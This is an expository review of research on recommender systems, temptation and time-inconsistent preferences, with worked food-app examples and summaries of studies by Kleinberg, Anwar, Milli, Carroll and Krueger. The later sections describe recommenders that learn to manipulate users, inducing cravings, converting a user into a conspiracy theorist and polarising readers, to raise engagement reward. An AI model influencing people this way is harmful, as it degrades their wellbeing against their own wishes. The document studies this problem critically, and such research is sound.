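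Volunteers rated 500 films on how much people feel they should watch them and how much people want to watch them. The researchers used these ratings to estimate a score for each of the other films in the catalogue. The worthiest film by this measure was *Kokoda Frontline*, a 1942 wartime documentary. The researchers estimated that the same customer would keep it about a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*.

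They then looked at pairs of films that a customer had rented one after the other. Customers returned the second film before the first in 13.3% of cases when the first was the worthier of the two, and in 11.3% when it was the less worthy. Some customers had probably finished the first film before the second arrived, so the true gap may be larger. Still, the measured gap is only two percentage points, and when the researchers analysed each customer separately, only 55% showed a tendency in the predicted direction. The tendency to hold on to worthy films also shrank as customers gained experience with the service. Milkman and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people learn about their own weakness, since customers would have had no reason to drop the habit if it had served them well.

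None of these experiments involved recommender software, so they can support only the first part of the argument, that people tend to choose more tempting things for now than for later. The strongest result, from Amsterdam, came when someone held out a single free snack to people, which is also the setting most like a push notification.

### When a changed choice is not an inconsistent one

*Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2021) argues that data on people reversing their earlier choices are much weaker evidence of time inconsistency than researchers have supposed. People learn things between the two choices, including how they feel that day, so reversals can be systematic, frequent and always in the same direction without any inconsistency.

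Their example is a choice of snacks, and it carries over easily to the donut. Suppose that on 80% of evenings the user would enjoy the donut slightly more than the noodles, by 1 unit. On the other 20% she is queasy, and the noodles are better by 5. At lunchtime she cannot tell which kind of evening it will be, so she compares the averages:

0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2

Noodles are the better plan, and she plans on them every day. On four evenings out of five, she finds that she feels fine and buys the donut. She makes the right choice every time, although an observer would see her repeatedly break her plan in favour of the unhealthy food. An app that held her to the noodles would make her worse off on most evenings.

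Strack and Taubinsky prove that, under common assumptions about preferences, a consistent person could have produced the data unless the later choice contradicts the earlier ranking every time. In the Amsterdam snack experiment, 18% of those who had planned on fruit took it even in the groups that switched most, so by this standard the experiment cannot establish inconsistency on its own.

Sadoff and colleagues had tried to answer such objections. In Chicago all the fruit and vegetables were perishable and none of the snacks were, so customers might have swapped fruit just because it arrived bruised. But in Los Angeles most foods of both kinds were perishable, and the shift towards snacks was almost as large. They also gave some Los Angeles customers a second surprise exchange. Of the 34 who had swapped something the first time, 28 did so again, which suggests a stable trait. But 29 of the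 51 who had kept their first basket swapped the second time, which looks more like the effect of changing circumstances.

Sadoff and colleagues' other defence was that random shocks should not push choices in a consistent direction. The queasy user is a counterexample, because many small shocks favour the donut and a few large ones favour the noodles. They also report a statistical test that rejects consistent preferences, but it assumes that the shocks to every food are independent and follow one particular symmetric pattern, the same in advance and at the door, which is the point in dispute.

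A better design measures how strongly people prefer an option as well as which one they pick. Strack and Taubinsky recommend asking people, both in advance and at the moment of choice, how much of some other good they would give up to get one option instead of the other. The value of that good must not depend on their mood or hunger, as with money they will receive much later. If each unit in the example is worth a dollar, the queasy user would give up 20 cents at lunchtime to have noodles. In the evening she would give up $1 for the donut four times out of five and $5 for the noodles the fifth time, which averages to the same 20 cents for noodles. If she were inconsistent, her evening answers would on average favour the donut more than her lunchtime answer did. Strack and Taubinsky think a few recent experiments come close to meeting these conditions, including one by Augenblick and Rabin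 on when people choose to do unpleasant work.

Another test is whether people will commit to a choice in advance. The queasy user would refuse a binding order for noodles, because she would lose the donut on the evenings when she prefers it. Someone who chooses to give up the chance to change her mind must have some other motive. Strack and Taubinsky accept that such a choice shows she is not an ordinary consistent person, though it does not show how inconsistent she is.

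### Why few people tie their own hands

If giving in were a serious problem and people knew it, we would expect a large market for commitment devices. In *Intertemporal Choice*, Ericson and Laibson (2018) count among the field's open questions why pure commitment is so rare in markets and why people will usually pay so little for it, even in experiments designed to measure demand.

Demand for commitment may be low partly because commitment looks less valuable from a distance. At the start of the walk, the noodles are ahead of the donut by only 0.16, but at the donut shop's door they are behind by 4.58. When she sets off, a sophisticated user would therefore give up at most 0.16 units of pleasure to secure her noodles, and only 0.13 if she could take the seven-minute detour. A naive user would give up nothing, since she expects to walk past the shop without stopping. People with unpredictable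 evenings have a good reason to stay flexible, and some of them may have no problem with self-control. Low demand for commitment is consistent with all of these cases, so it cannot show that users are content with what they choose at the door.

Sadoff and colleagues tested who accepts a free commitment. Before a later delivery, they asked customers whether they wanted to be able to make exchanges again or to commit to their order. Overall, 53% chose to commit, but only 44% of customers who had previously exchanged something did so, compared with 60% of those who had not. The customers who seemed to need the commitment most were less likely to accept it, and offering it had no detectable effect on the contents of the final baskets.

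The researchers explain this by suggesting that people with the largest self-control problems are less aware of them, which would make them naive users. But the result would look the same if customers whose needs vary more from day to day both swapped more often and had more reason to keep the option of swapping. Accepting a free commitment doesn't prove much either, because a customer who expects to keep her basket loses nothing by accepting. O'Donoghue and Rabin make a related point about shoppers who pay extra for small packets of snacks. These shoppers may be guarding against overeating at home, or they may wrongly predict each time that they will not want many.

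Sadoff and colleagues also estimated what would happen if the delivery service made every advance order final. This would affect about 45% of customers. It would leave around 15% of customers worse off judged by the preferences they showed in advance, and around 30% judged by those they showed at the door. To settle cases where the two conflict, the researchers estimated a third set of preferences from the foods that each customer had never exchanged. By that measure, half of the inconsistent customers were worse off because of their inconsistency. Making orders final only for customers with a clear estimated loss would affect about 20% of people, and between 0.2% and 7% would be worse off, depending on which preferences are used to judge the outcome.

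## What a user's choices reveal about what the user wants

The food app has a log of five donut orders and knows nothing of the user's lunchtime plans. The case for offering her a sixth donut rests on what economists call revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they prefer. Applied to the log, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Users choose what they want.
2. The log records what users choose.
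3. So the log shows what users want.

Kleinberg and colleagues point out that engineers who estimate preferences from clicks or viewing time assume, roughly, that users' choices reveal what they want. This assumption is often reasonable. If a user orders ramen every time an app shows her ramen and udon side by side, she very probably prefers ramen, and she knows her own tastes better than any engineer does.

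The word "want" in the first premise is ambiguous. If it means whatever moves her at the moment of ordering, the premise is true by definition, but then the company can learn from the log only what she is likely to order next. If it means what she would endorse on reflection, the premise is false whenever she gives in at the donut shop or orders the donut because she wrongly believes that the noodle shop is closed.

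The second premise is only partly true of most logs. When she orders food, she chooses from a set of options, but the app records only the ones it displayed, not the soup in her fridge. It also has no record of the evenings when she left her phone in her bag and walked home by another street, and those evenings may be the best evidence of what she wants. A viewing log can also include episodes that autoplay started and nobody chose.

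Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, gives the example of a dieter who hides biscuits at the back of a cupboard but occasionally eats them. A household robot that took every lapse as a sign of the dieter's goals might try to help by moving the biscuits to the kitchen table. But the dieter also chose to hide the biscuits, which suggests a wish to avoid eating them.

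### Working backwards from a biased choice

Evans and colleagues built an algorithm that can learn from both kinds of choice. It starts with a model of how a person with given tastes, beliefs and biases would walk through the grid of streets. It then uses Bayes' rule to find which combinations of these would make an observed walk likely.

Suppose an engineer thinks a user is equally likely to be one of two types. The first likes donuts best and orders one on 95% of the evenings when the app offers it. The second prefers noodles but is easily tempted, and orders the donut on 80% of those evenings. Five donut orders in a row are about 2.4 times as likely from the donut lover, so the probability that the user prefers noodles falls from 50% to 30%. The engineer then learns that on Saturday the user took a longer street that avoids the donut shop. If tempted users do that on 40% of Saturdays and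 donut lovers on 5%, the probability that the user prefers noodles rises to 77%. The detour is stronger evidence than the five orders because a donut lover has so little reason to avoid the shop.

The algorithm estimates how much the walker values each restaurant, which ones she believes are open, whether and how steeply she discounts the future, whether she is naive or sophisticated, and how erratically she acts. Earlier methods usually treated every departure from the best plan as random error. If a person repeatedly gives in to the same temptation, researchers using such a method may conclude that she never wanted the other option.

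According to the algorithm, the walker who sets out for the vegetarian cafe and ends up in a donut store is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the donut store, because otherwise she would not have headed for the cafe. But she cannot value it much more, because then she would have resisted the donuts.

In another case the algorithm was given three walks by one person. Two ended at the donut store, and one went the long way round to the cafe. The algorithm still assigned a probability of 0.59, give or take 0.05, to her preferring the cafe. That probability is higher if the algorithm starts from the assumption that erratic behaviour is rarer. A version without time inconsistency inferred that she preferred donuts. It could account for the walk to the cafe only as noise, which also made its predictions about her next choice vague.

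Evans and colleagues then asked people to judge the same kinds of walk. In one experiment, 120 participants had already seen two trips that suggested the walker liked the cafe, and they knew that the walker had accurate information about the restaurants. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or avoided it.

Other participants saw no earlier trips and did not know what the walker knew. They wrote their own explanations, 31 for the walk to the donut store and 40 for the detour. They mentioned temptation less often than mistaken beliefs or simple tastes. Some thought he had not known about a nearer donut store, or had headed for the noodle shop and found it closed. The algorithm's three leading explanations for each walk were the same as the participants'.

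Finally, 50 people judged the three-walk case, and 54% of them thought the walker preferred the cafe. The margin of error was 7 points either way, so this result is compatible with an even split. The walker was also imaginary, so these experiments could test only whether the algorithm reasons as people do, not whether it finds out what a real person wants. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard of comparison is a priority for further work.

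Such an algorithm also depends on the right model of the bias. *Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning with system 1 and system 2* describes a simulated walker on a grid with a donut and a kale smoothie. Her impulsive side likes the donut, her deliberate side likes the smoothie, and overriding the impulse takes effort. She takes the donut if she starts close to it and walks around it if she starts further away.

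An algorithm that assumed a single consistent set of preferences inferred that a person liked donuts, even though it was given information about how she discounted the future. Two other algorithms allowed for a conflict between her impulsive side and a side that could overrule it, but they differed in whether they assumed the impulsive side foresees being overruled. Each recovered the conflict when its assumption was correct. When the assumption was wrong, one still got the order of her preferences right, and the other made the same mistake as the first algorithm.

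### Two selves and one session length

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the well-meaning company observes only how long a user stays as she scrolls through a stream of items. Four numbers determine what happens between her impulsive self and her forward-looking self:

- p, the moreishness of the content, is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self. If it does, she moves on to the next item without deciding to.
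- q, the span, is the probability after each item that the forward-looking self is still interested.
- v is the average value of an item to the forward-looking self while that interest lasts.
- W is what she could have got by doing something else with the time.

When an item does not hook her, the forward-looking self decides whether to stay. Once its interest has run out, every further item brings it nothing and costs it W. The average length of a session, in items, is

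1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

and its average value to her, net of what she gave up, is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the items she wants, and the second covers the items she sees after that because she can't stop. Moreishness lengthens the session and lowers its value. The forward-looking self foresees this and opens the app only if the expected value is positive.

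Suppose W is 1 and q is 0.8, so she wants five items on average. The table shows what happens as the content becomes more moreish, first with v fixed at 3 and then with v = 3 + p, so that more moreish items are also somewhat better.

| Moreishness p | Session length | Value if v = 3 | Value if v = 3 + p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 | 11.5 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 | 5.5 |
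| 0.95 | She stops visiting | – | – |

If v is fixed, every increase in engagement leaves her worse off. If v rises with p, engagement and value increase together until p reaches about 0.55, after which engagement keeps rising while value falls. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in both cases the content that maximises engagement gives the user zero value. The company sees her sessions grow longer until she suddenly deletes the app.

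More engagement can also mean more value for the user. If the company keeps p at 0 and raises q from 0.8 to 0.9, the average session grows from 5 items to 10, and its value doubles from 10 to 20. If the company instead keeps q at 0.8 and raises p from 0 to 5/6, the average session also grows to 10 items, but its value falls from 10 to 5. An A/B test that measured only session length would give the same result for both changes.

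Engagement can mislead even when content is not moreish (p is 0). Suppose a user wants to connect her headphones to her phone. One excellent video with a value of 9 answers her question, for a net value of 8. If she is instead shown a string of mediocre videos worth 2 each, she watches five on average, for a net value of 5. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever maximising engagement gives a user less value than she could have had, the chosen content either is more moreish than the best content or has a longer span and a lower value per item.

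Conversely, engagement is a good guide to what users want when none of the available content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that educational science videos may be closer to this case than celebrity gossip is, though they stress that this depends on the user.

A company could look for signs of moreishness by changing its platform's design. If autoplay increases viewing of gossip much more than viewing of science, the gossip is probably more moreish. If many users leave straight after a suggested break, their forward-looking selves had probably lost interest already. Both inferences depend on the company being right about how autoplay and breaks affect people.

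### Return visits as a better signal

In this model, the forward-looking self always decides whether to open the app, so the number of people who visit carries information that session length does not. Suppose four users see the same content, with v at 3 and q at 0.8. Their alternatives are worth 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5. If p is 0, all four visit and see 5 items each, 20 in total. If p rises to 0.8, the two with the better alternatives stay away, and the other two see 9 items each, 18 in total. Average session length rises by 80%, but the number of visits halves.

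Psychologists often call impulsive thinking system 1 and deliberate thinking system 2. *System-2 Recommenders*, a 2024 paper by Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, takes its name from this distinction. According to Anwar and colleagues, the paper proposes using the probability that a user returns as a sign of her long-term satisfaction. The recommender would favour items that bring her back later over items that only keep her watching now.

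*Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) contains a related model of how return visits could reflect value. A user's rate of interaction with the service rises if what she consumed was worth more to her than a certain threshold, and falls if it was worth less. If recommendations are consistently poor, the rate drops to zero and she leaves. On these assumptions alone, consistently good recommendations would increase the rate indefinitely, so the model also includes a level of interest that runs down with extended use. A drop in visits could therefore mean that the recommendations were bad or that she has had enough for now.

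Return visits have other weaknesses as a signal. In the table above, the value of a session falls from 10 to 1 without the company losing any visits, because the user keeps coming as long as the value is positive. A naive user may return every evening, believing each time that she will stop after five items. Links from friends can bring her to the platform before her forward-looking self has decided whether to visit, as Kleinberg and colleagues note about media embedded in other services. The user who has successfully connected her headphones has no reason to come back.

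### Temptation, enrichment and the soup at home

Kleinberg and colleagues study how long a user stays, while Anwar and colleagues study which item she picks. In the earlier example, where enrichment had a weight of 0.3, the donut scored 6.9 and the noodles 4.2, even though the donut's enrichment was 2 and the noodles' was 7.

Simply recommending the dish with the highest enrichment can fail, because the user also has what Anwar and colleagues call an outside option, which is whatever she could have instead of anything on the platform. Suppose the app can offer noodles, fried noodles or nothing. Fried noodles have an enrichment of 5 and a temptation of 8, so they score 7.1. On some evenings her outside option is the donut shop, and on others it is a homemade soup with an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 2, which scores 3.8. The table shows what she eats and how much enrichment she gets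 from it:

| The app offers | She passes the donut shop | She has soup at home |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Donut, 2 | Soup, 8 |
| Noodles | Donut, 2 | Noodles, 7 |
| Fried noodles | Fried noodles, 5 | Fried noodles, 5 |

When she is near the donut shop, the app should offer a compromise tempting enough for her to accept. When she has soup, it should offer nothing, because even the noodles would lead her to something worse. If the app cannot tell which kind of evening it is but knows that she passes the donut shop on 60% of them, it should offer fried noodles, which bring 5 on average, compared with 4.4 for no offer and 4.0 for noodles. The recommender that Anwar and colleagues propose makes this calculation in every round.

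*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* sets out two rules for when a recommender should suggest a place to go and when it should stay silent. Under the first, it makes a suggestion only if the outing will probably be worth the travel time and money. Under the second, it does so only if the suggestion is expected to be nearly as good as the best alternative available to the user.

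To use such a recommender, a company would have to estimate enrichment and temptation, because it can't observe either. Anwar and colleagues assume that ratings reflect enrichment more than choices do, so a dish that people often order but rate poorly is probably tempting. They also assume that the scores of outside options follow a bell curve, and that the company can learn the average enrichment of those options from the user, for example through a short survey.

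The researchers tested the method on MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings from about 201,000 people. MovieLens records which films people rated but not which films they could choose from, so the researchers had to construct the choices. They took 25 ratings from each sampled user, ordered them by time and generated a plausible list of recommendations for each moment. When a user had rated a film outside the sample, they counted it as an outside option. They assumed that the ratings were free of temptation, estimated how tempting each film was to each user, and simulated 50 rounds of viewing.

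The simulated users got more enrichment from the new recommender than from those based on ratings or clicks. But the simulation treated the estimates as the truth, and its users chose exactly as the model assumes people do. The result therefore supports the calculation much more than it supports the model's assumptions about human behaviour. Anwar and colleagues also acknowledge that the model is a better fit for a service where people pick one film than for a feed where seeing a post is almost the same as consuming it.

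### Why a longer log does not settle it

Milli proves that in one standard economic model, a company would not find out what its users want, however much data it had on their choices. In the model, by the economists Gul and Pesendorfer, each item has a temptation value and a commitment value, which is what the item is worth to a person who has bound herself to it in advance. When she chooses, she takes the item with the highest sum of the two values.

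Suppose Anna's commitment values are 2 for the donut and 6 for the noodles, and her temptation values are 7 and 1. The sums are 9 and 7, so she orders the donut. Bella's commitment values are 6 for the donut and 2 for the noodles, and her temptation values are 3 and 5. Her sums are also 9 and 7, so she will make the same choice as Anna every time, though Anna would rather commit to the noodles and Bella to the donut. Milli shows that for any record of choices, however long, a second possible user would have produced the same record but has commitment values that rank all the items in the opposite order.

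A company could tell Anna and Bella apart by asking which menu they would prefer to face. In the model, a menu is worth the highest sum among its dishes minus the highest temptation among them. For Anna, a menu with only noodles is worth 6 and a menu with both dishes is worth 9 − 7 = 2, so she would prefer an app without donuts. For Bella, the noodle menu is worth 2 and the full menu is worth 9 − 5 = 4, so she would keep the donuts.

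This is also why the detour was informative in the walks that Evans and colleagues studied, since taking a street without a donut shop amounts to choosing a shorter menu. A user need not compare every possible menu. Twenty dishes can make over a million menus, but Milli shows that these fall into at most 210 groups, each containing menus of equal value, and gives an efficient way to rank the groups. The proof assumes, however, that the user foresees her temptations correctly, and a naive user would see no reason to remove the donut from the menu.

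Engineers usually judge a model of users by how well it predicts behaviour, but this test can favour the wrong model. Milli constructs an example with two models of the same nine observations. One assigns the observed behaviour four times the probability that the other does, but is worse at recovering the goals behind it.

### Who says the donut is the mistake?

All these methods can be criticised as paternalistic. The user is an adult who ordered a donut five times, and an engineer who decides that she really wanted noodles may be substituting his own idea of a good dinner for hers.

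Anwar and colleagues reply that their recommender imposes no moral standard and only helps users get what they themselves want. In their view, every recommender has to serve either the self that is tempted or the self that reflects, so a company that maximises clicks has also taken a side. They are right that ranking by clicks isn't neutral, but they assume that the reflective self has the better claim, and someone who thinks spontaneous pleasures matter just as much can reject that. The company also has to estimate enrichment, and if its estimate is wrong, it will override users' choices to satisfy preferences they don't have.

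The objection is much weaker if the user says that the donut was a mistake. She could say so in advance, for example by ordering noodles at lunchtime. Anwar and colleagues suggest letting people choose in advance between their recommender and one based on engagement. They predict that users would always choose their recommender, because it serves the self that chooses in advance. That prediction depends on users knowing that they need help. An advance choice can also be the worse one, as it was for the user who planned every lunchtime to eat noodles but was right to buy a donut on the evenings when she felt well.

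She could also say afterwards that she regrets the donut, but by then the pleasure is over and she still feels sick. In the earlier walk past the donut shop, the donut gave her 10 units of pleasure followed by 6 units of sickness. It was still better than going hungry, but if asked a minute later, she would have been feeling her worst. A company that set out to minimise regret could drive users away, since people who never visit regret nothing. It could also make its product worse. In the table where moreish items are also better, sessions are worth 11.5 when she sees one unwanted item on average, but only 10 when she sees none.

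Explicit controls let a user object to a post while she is using the app. Milli's thesis includes a system for Twitter (now X) that treats the use of a rarely used control, such as "don't show me this", as strong evidence about whether a user values a post. The system uses data from the users who press it to estimate how strongly likes, replies and other behaviour indicate value in general. Milli applied it to data from millions of users. The method needs a reliable estimate of how likely a user is to value a post she has asked not to see, which cannot be obtained from the log. A control also works only if she uses it, and a user who is enjoying a tempting post has no reason to press a button that would take it away.

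## When recommendations change what the user wants later

It is easier to infer a user's wants from her choices if those wants do not change. But what she ate last week can affect what she wants this week, and the app influenced what she ate.

### Four changes that look alike in a log

Suppose a food app offers the user both donuts and noodles every evening for a month. In the first two weeks she mostly orders noodles, and in the last two mostly donuts. At least four different changes could have produced this log:

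- Satiation: she has eaten so many noodles that she is temporarily tired of them.
- Learning: she tried a donut, found it better than she expected, and now orders with more accurate beliefs. Her tastes are the same as before.
- Habit or craving: recent donuts make her want another one tonight, but the pull fades if she goes without for long enough.
- Preference shift: she has come to like donuts more than she used to, and still will next year.

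If the user is satiated, the app should offer her more variety. If she has learned that she likes donuts, the app has helped her. A craving is more worrying, and a shift in her preferences could be good or bad for her.

The company could tell the four explanations apart by running an experiment on users with such a log. It would replace both dishes with curry for a few days in one random group, and remove both for two months in another. It would also ask users before each meal how much they expected to enjoy it, and afterwards how much they did. The table shows the expected results under each explanation.

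| What changed | Choice after a few days of curry | Choice after two months without either | Her ratings of donuts after eating them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satiation with noodles | Noodles | Noodles | Steady |
| Learning | Donuts | Donuts | Steady from the first donut |
| Craving | Donuts | Noodles | High for now, lower after the break |
| Preference shift | Donuts | Donuts | Rise over the weeks and stay high |

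Curry gives her a rest from noodles but doesn't reduce a craving for donuts, so the short break identifies satiation and the long break identifies craving. The ratings separate the other two explanations, because a user who has only learned something changes her expectations but enjoys the food as much as before. The company would also need a randomly chosen comparison group that got no donut offers from the start, since cold weather or an enthusiastic colleague could have caused the change.

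Real results would be less tidy, since some habits outlast two months and a user can be tired of noodles and crave donuts at once. The difference between a habit and a taste is also partly one of degree. In *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences*, Agarwal and Brown (2024) model a user who picks from a menu with probabilities that depend on her memory of past choices. At every step, the weight of each past choice is multiplied by a constant factor below one. Suppose she has eaten only donuts for a long time and then has noodles on three evenings. Donuts now make up one eighth of her memory if the factor is 0.5, but still 97% if it is 0.99. If she likes best what she remembers most, her preference for donuts was a passing habit in the first case and is close to a lasting taste in the second.

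People also change their answers when no recommender is involved. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 such choices, and the researchers repeated six of them twice in every session. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions, over a period of up to two weeks, changed their response to the same case about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the case involved more trade-offs. Some seemed to simplify their reasoning over time, for example by considering fewer facts about the patients, while others seemed to vary at random.

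The study was about choosing between patients, which differs from choosing dinner, and most of the 1,410 people who started it are missing from the results. But it shows why the comparison group matters. If 15% of users who said they preferred noodles say a week later that they prefer donuts, the app may not have caused the change.

### A calm user and a craving user

Suppose now that donuts leave the user wanting more, rather than tired as in the earlier model. Each evening she is either calm or craving, and the reward again measures engagement.

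| User tonight | Offer | Reward tonight | User tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | Donuts | 5 | Craving |
| Calm | Noodles | 6 | Calm |
| Craving | Donuts | 10 | Craving |
| Craving | Noodles | 2 | Calm |

Her wellbeing is a separate quantity that the app does not observe. It is +3 on a day when she eats noodles while calm and −2 on a day when she eats donuts while craving.

A myopic app offers a calm user noodles because they earn 6 and donuts earn 5. By luck, this serves her well, since noodles keep her calm. If a bug or a random trial makes the app offer donuts one evening, she is craving the next day, when donuts earn 10 and noodles 2. The app then offers donuts every evening until another accident, such as a closed donut shop, brings her noodles. If accidents in both directions are equally likely, she will spend about half her evenings craving in the long run, however rare the accidents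 are.

This is path dependence: two users with identical tastes, using identical software, end up with different dinners because of one evening.

A far-sighted app does not wait for an accident. For a calm user, the two plans worth comparing are

noodles for ever: 6/(1 − γ)

donuts for ever: 5 + 10γ/(1 − γ)

Multiplying both by 1 − γ shows that donuts are better for the app when 5 + 5γ > 6, that is, when γ is above 0.2. The first donut brings the app 1 unit less engagement tonight but 4 more on every later evening, so even an app that discounts future engagement fairly heavily will recommend it. The app only has to learn from its data that users order more after a donut than before, which requires no concept of craving.

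Over 30 evenings, without discounting, the noodle plan brings the company 180 and the donut plan 295. The user's wellbeing totals +90 under the noodle plan. Under the donut plan, she loses 2 on each of the last 29 evenings, a total of −58, not counting the effect of the first donut.

At γ = 0.9, an app that maximises engagement therefore offers noodles every evening if donuts make its user tired, but donuts every evening if they make her crave more. Lengthening the horizon prevents harm in the first case but causes it in the second.

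Now suppose the company could measure wellbeing and used it as the reward. A craving user who gets noodles has one unpleasant evening, say −4, and is then calm again. A myopic app would still offer her donuts, since −2 is better than −4. For an app that also counts future evenings, donuts are worth −2/(1 − γ) and noodles are worth −4 + 3γ/(1 − γ), so it offers noodles when γ is above 2/7, or about 0.29. The longer horizon helps the user here only because the reward measures her wellbeing.

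### Rewards that change with the user

Replacing orders with ratings would not fix the problem. Suppose the numbers in the table are the user's honest ratings of each meal. Once she craves donuts, she rates them 10, so an app that maximises ratings over time will still create the craving.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give a general account of this situation in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Models of sequential recommendation usually have a single reward function. Theirs has one for each "cognitive state" the person could be in, which covers everything that affects how she evaluates things, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The same dinner can score differently in two states. If one policy is best under the reward function of every state the person could reach, the designer can use it. Otherwise, Carroll and colleagues call the situation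 normatively ambiguous, and the designer has to decide which states' evaluations count before anyone can calculate what the system should do.

A policy counts as influencing the user if her evaluations develop differently under it than they would have if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive to influence her if every optimal policy for that objective influences her. If the user would have stayed calm without the app, maximising engagement with γ above 0.2 creates such an incentive.

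In the main example, Bob does not want a recommender to show him conspiracy theories. He initially rates being shown one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further one at +100. These ratings cancel out over two steps, so from the third step onwards, a system that adds up Bob's ratings at each moment does better by converting him.

Researchers had disagreed about whether a short or a long horizon is safer. Some had argued for keeping systems myopic so that they have no incentive to change users, while others had pointed out that harmful influence can increase reward within a single step. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating three effects of a longer horizon. First, a system can learn forms of influence that take many steps, such as teaching someone a difficult idea or gradually manipulating them. Second, influence that lowers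 reward at first has more time to make up for it, as with Bob and the first donut. Third, the system can take into account later losses that a myopic system ignores, such as users losing trust in a feed full of clickbait.

They prove a result about the second effect for cases in which a person's evaluations can change only once and cannot change back. If the system can earn a higher average reward after the change than it ever could without it, causing the change is optimal over some long enough horizon. The theorem does not strictly cover our craving user, because she can recover, but her result depends on the same comparison, between a reward of 10 an evening after the change and 6 without it.

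### Whose wants should count?

A designer choosing which preferences to serve has three obvious options: what the user wants at the start, at each moment, or at the end. Each has counterexamples, though all three seem reasonable at first.

Counting a user's current wants means scoring each moment by the standards she has at that moment. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks roughly do this, because each click comes from the user as she is at the time. The argument for this approach is that she is the one living through the moment. Bob is a hard case for it because most of his evaluations are favourable, but he makes them after the system has changed him against his earlier wishes.

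Judging by what people want in the end is appealing because they often understand an experience better once it is over. Carroll and colleagues describe a hard case in which Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If the assistant maximises her eventual satisfaction, soothing her worries about her health may work better than encouraging good habits. Alice then ends up eating badly and truly content, although her earlier self would have been horrified. This standard can favour influence even sooner than the previous one does. A donut tonight turns the calm user into someone who rates it 10, while noodles leave her as someone who rates them 6, so the donut scores higher after a single evening.

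If the app scores everything by the user's initial wants, it won't create a craving in her if she starts out calm. But if she is already craving donuts when she first uses the app, it will keep offering them forever, even if a holiday leaves her calm and she now asks for noodles. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Initial wants can also justify changing a person. Their example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man who wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him into writing poetry. Once he is a poet he hates it, but the assistant keeps him at it because his earlier self would have approved.

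Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards. One of the others counts the wants a person would have developed without the system. This allows for natural growth, but someone who walks past a donut shop every evening might develop a craving on their own, and the app would then have to serve it. Another standard requires that the person's wants develop exactly as they would have without the system, which in most of their examples means the system can't do anything.

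Their own proposal lets the system act only if the result is at least as good as having no system, according to every set of wants the person could come to have. A tutor who teaches a child to read would probably pass. Bob's recommender may not show him any conspiracy theories, but the standard counts wants that Bob would have only if the system broke this rule. With a wider range of possible wants, almost any action will fail by at least one set of them. In the donut model, if the user would have eaten noodles without the app, the app may offer her only noodles.

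We cannot tell which standard is right from the numbers alone. Suppose "donuts" in the table stands for playing the piano and "noodles" for watching television. On her first evening at the piano, she enjoys it slightly less than television, 5 against 6. Once she is used to it, she loves it, and an evening of television bores her. Few people would object if a friend talked her into the first lesson, even though the numbers are the same as in the donut example. Carroll and colleagues make the same point by retelling Bob's story so that the influence seems welcome. In our donut model, we can settle the matter using the wellbeing figures, but only because someone supplied them.

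One solution might be to ask the user which changes she would welcome. Alice's first request in effect answered that question. But Carroll and colleagues list as a limitation that their model cannot directly represent a user's wants about her own wants. The model also requires the designer to know how the user would evaluate everything in every state, which is far more than any company knows. And it requires "doing nothing" to have a clear meaning, which is doubtful for a feed that must show something. The researchers take some comfort in the fact that people manage to help friends whose wants are changing without a theory of which wants count.

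### Earlier experiments on simulated users

Before this work, several groups had tested whether learning algorithms would discover such incentives by themselves. They used simulated users because deliberately trying to change real people's opinions would raise ethical problems.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) observe in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a recommender can improve its predictions either by learning more about its users or by making its users more predictable. It can do the second by changing people's interests or by changing who uses the service. A news site that publishes inflammatory articles may attract people with extreme views and drive moderates away, so that its average reader becomes more extreme although no individual reader has changed. A company that looks only at aggregate figures could easily mistake this for a change in individual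 readers' preferences.

Their most surprising result is that myopic learners can still give up immediate reward for later reward. They built a simple task in which one option loses half a point now and gains a whole point at the next step. A learner with γ = 0 should not take this option, and basic learners didn't. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of these learners took the option, although γ was still 0. Learners that had taken it earlier were receiving the later points when the method compared scores, so the method copied them. Q-learning, another common algorithm, which estimates the value of each action from experience, kept taking the option in three of five runs with γ = 0 and no population-based training.

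The same thing could happen to a company that tests many versions of a myopic food app. Suppose one version has a bug that shows every new user a donut on the first evening. After 30 evenings, that version has earned 295 per user and the others 180, so the company launches it. The company chose it by comparing a month of orders, even though no part of the software plans ahead.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing a user an article at the top of the page always increased her interest in its topic and affected how likely she was to come back. With population-based training, the recommender learned more quickly to predict clicks, and the users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. The researchers tried to remove the incentive by rotating learners between separate groups of users, so that no learner would benefit from its own earlier influence. This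 worked well on the simple tasks but not on the news recommender.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Charles Evans studied political polarisation. Their recommender makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and its reward depends on clicks. A "strong left" user initially clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Each article from the opposing side makes a partisan user more likely to click on articles from her own side, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on studies in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation.

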